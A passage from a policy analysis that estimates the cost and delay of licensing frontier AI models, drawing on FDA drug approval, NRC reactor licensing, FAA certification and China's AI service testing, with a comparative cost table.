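The most serious difficulty is measuring the risk. A catastrophe from AI would be rare or unprecedented, so regulators have no large sample from which to calculate its probability. Testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

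China avoids this difficulty by testing for common, well-defined failures. If a model gives a forbidden answer 5% of the time, a sample of 1,000 will reveal it. But no sample of ordinary answers can show that a model has less than a one in ten million chance of contributing to a disaster, the kind of target in the imaginary safety case described earlier.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet but could develop, as they did for drug approval over most of a century. They suggest learning first from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, while testing methods improve. They also warn that if regulators go slowly, the worst risks might materialise before they have learned enough, and might be hard to recover from.

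The lack of an agreed list of tests could make the cost estimate too high or too low. A regulator might ask for little and approve quickly, or it might keep asking for more evidence because no amount would settle the question. In the second case, both the hours and the delay would be much larger than forecast from a fixed form.

### Why approval tends to become more expensive

The cost of drug development rose by 8.6% a year after inflation between 1950 and 2009, according to *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. At that rate, it doubles about every eight and a half years. The review article *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all.

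Regulation is only one possible cause. *Changing R&D models* attributes the cost to low success rates, and suggests that larger trials and expensive new technology may have added to it. Some easy discoveries may also have been made first. But regulators influence trial size, and an approval system can raise costs over time in several ways.

Licensing standards change, usually after something goes wrong. Under the American drug law of 1906, officials could remove a harmful drug from sale but could not stop a company from launching it. The United States began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell attribute these changes to both scientific progress and particular crises. Each change probably protected patients, and each added tests that later applicants had to run.

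Changing a standard is most expensive halfway through a project. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in 2006, then in 2009 adopted a rule requiring new designs to account for the impact of a large aircraft. Westinghouse redesigned the building around the reactor. The NRC at first rejected the new structure and didn't approve the amended design until the end of 2011. AI standards are likely to change much faster than reactor standards.

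New demands can also arise during a review without any change in the rules, so counting only the first filing would miss a large part of the work. The FDA expects companies to file 1,942 amendments a year to unapproved applications, supplements and resubmissions, and estimates that each takes 80 hours. That comes to 155,360 hours, about two-thirds of the 232,441 hours it estimates for writing the original applications.

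Officials who want to avoid blame also have a reason to be cautious and ask for one more study. If an official approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress may hold hearings, but nobody can identify the people who died waiting for a delayed drug that would have saved as many. Aviation regulators also became more cautious after the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and it began returning part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025.

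The imbalance may be weaker for AI. The restrictions of June 2026 were front-page news within hours, and Anthropic and OpenAI have millions of customers who notice when a model disappears. But an official who approved a model that later caused a catastrophe would face far more blame than any drug reviewer has.

### Regimes that became faster

Costs and delays can also fall. By the early 1990s the FDA had a backlog of overdue applications. In 1992 Congress let it charge fees and hire more reviewers, in return for commitments to meet deadlines. The FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* credits the change with a more predictable process and earlier access to new drugs. That is the agency's own judgement, but a regulator with more staff would probably work faster.

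The cost of each drug review has also fallen. RAPS's *Priority review voucher fees to decline in FY 2017* reports that the FDA then estimated the cost of a standard review at about $3.98 million. The 2024 figure was $2.79 million, 30% lower even before adjusting for inflation, though changes in accounting or in the mix of applications could explain some of the fall. Most of the growth in drug costs must therefore have come from producing the evidence rather than reviewing it.

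Regulators can also reduce the cost of evidence. The FDA now often accepts early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. This shortens trials, but the agency then depends on companies to complete the research after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research. An AI regulator that gave early permission in return for later tests would need to check that the tests were done.

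Nuclear licensing has also become cheaper for some applicants. A 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, cut the hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants from $318 to $148, according to Nuclear News' *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants* (2025). Part of the cut shifts costs away from these applicants without eliminating them, because the reduced rate excludes various support costs (NRC, 2026). Under the same year's rule, applicants also learn the maximum they could owe before they begin, which should make budgeting easier.

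There is some evidence of quicker decisions as well. NuScale's second, larger design won approval in May 2025, less than two years after the NRC accepted the application. The technical review of the first design took about three and a half years. Reviewers already knew most of the second design. An AI regulator could expect a similar reduction in review time for successive models from one developer, as long as it kept the staff who reviewed the earlier ones.

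Review speed depends on continued funding. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* reports that review times mostly held up after large job cuts. But it also cites analysts at RBC Capital Markets, who found that the agency completed 78% of approvals on time in the second half of 2025, down from the usual 85% to 90%, and blamed a staff shortage.

### What the comparison changes

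The table compares the five figures with the middle estimate for a leading AI developer. The hours for drug and reactor reviews are their costs divided by the hourly cost of staff time. The preparation time for China is the rough minimum calculated from its standard.

| | Drugs (US) | Reactors (US) | Airliners (US) | AI services (China) | Frontier AI licence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
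| Fee | $4.6 million | $337 an hour, or $154 for some work | None for US makers | None published | $2.5 million, if developers fund the regulator |
| Regulator's hours | 13,000–22,000 | 185,000–280,000 | 110,000–200,000 | Not published | 2,000 |
| Applicant's preparation | 1,921 hours, without trials | Over 2 million hours, with engineering | Not published | About 530 hours | 6,000 hours |
| Review time | 6 or 10 months as a target, 16 on average | About 3.5 years, then 2.5 for the formal rule | 5–8 years | Some months | 60 days in the 2024 model law |
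| Development cost | $173 million directly, $879 million with failures and capital | $1–2 billion | Over $32 billion (Boeing 787) | Varies widely | $660 million for the final run |
| Share without required testing | 1.5%–3% | 2.5%–7.5% | About 0.1% | Unknown | 0.8% |
| Share with required testing | Up to about 70% | 28%–58% | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the tests |

The estimate of 2,000 hours to review a frontier model now looks low. Drugs are probably a better guide than reactors or airliners, which have far more parts to check. If each review took 13,000 to 22,000 hours, as it does for drugs, 20 applications a year would need about 163 to 275 reviewers instead of 25. With the other 40 staff and the same cost per employee, the regulator would spend $92 million to $143 million a year, or $4.6 million to $7.2 million per model.

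That is an upper range, because a drug review covers factories, labels and thousands of patients' records. The middle estimate of $2.5 million per model would pay for nearly 6,000 hours of review, which may be enough once officials have some experience. But a new regulator with no agreed measure of the risk could easily need more time than the FDA does.

Using the drug figures raises the total cost of licensing a model that costs $660 million to train from $5.5 million to $7.6–10.2 million, or from 0.8% of training cost to 1.2–1.5%. For a frontier model trained for $70 million, the share rises from 8% to 11–15%. For the developer with a $5 million training run, licensing would cost 120–170% as much as the run itself, unless taxpayers or larger companies paid for the regulator.

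The allowance for required testing needs a larger correction. The earlier calculation assumed that costs that grow with training, such as extra tests and security, would be between zero and 1% of training cost. In drug development, the trials cost 45 times as much as the application and review. AI tests are unlikely to reach that ratio, because running a model through a benchmark costs thousands of dollars, while each trial patient costs tens of thousands. Still, a regulator that asked for months of supervised use before general release, or for much stronger security, could push these costs well above 1%. At 10% of training cost, they would add $66 million to the cost of licensing the $660 million model and bring the total to over 11% of training cost.

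The estimate should also cover a wider range of waiting times. The drug, reactor and aircraft regulators all take much longer than 60 days, and the FDA allows itself six months even for priority reviews. Six months is about as long as the model in the delay example was expected to stay on sale before being replaced.
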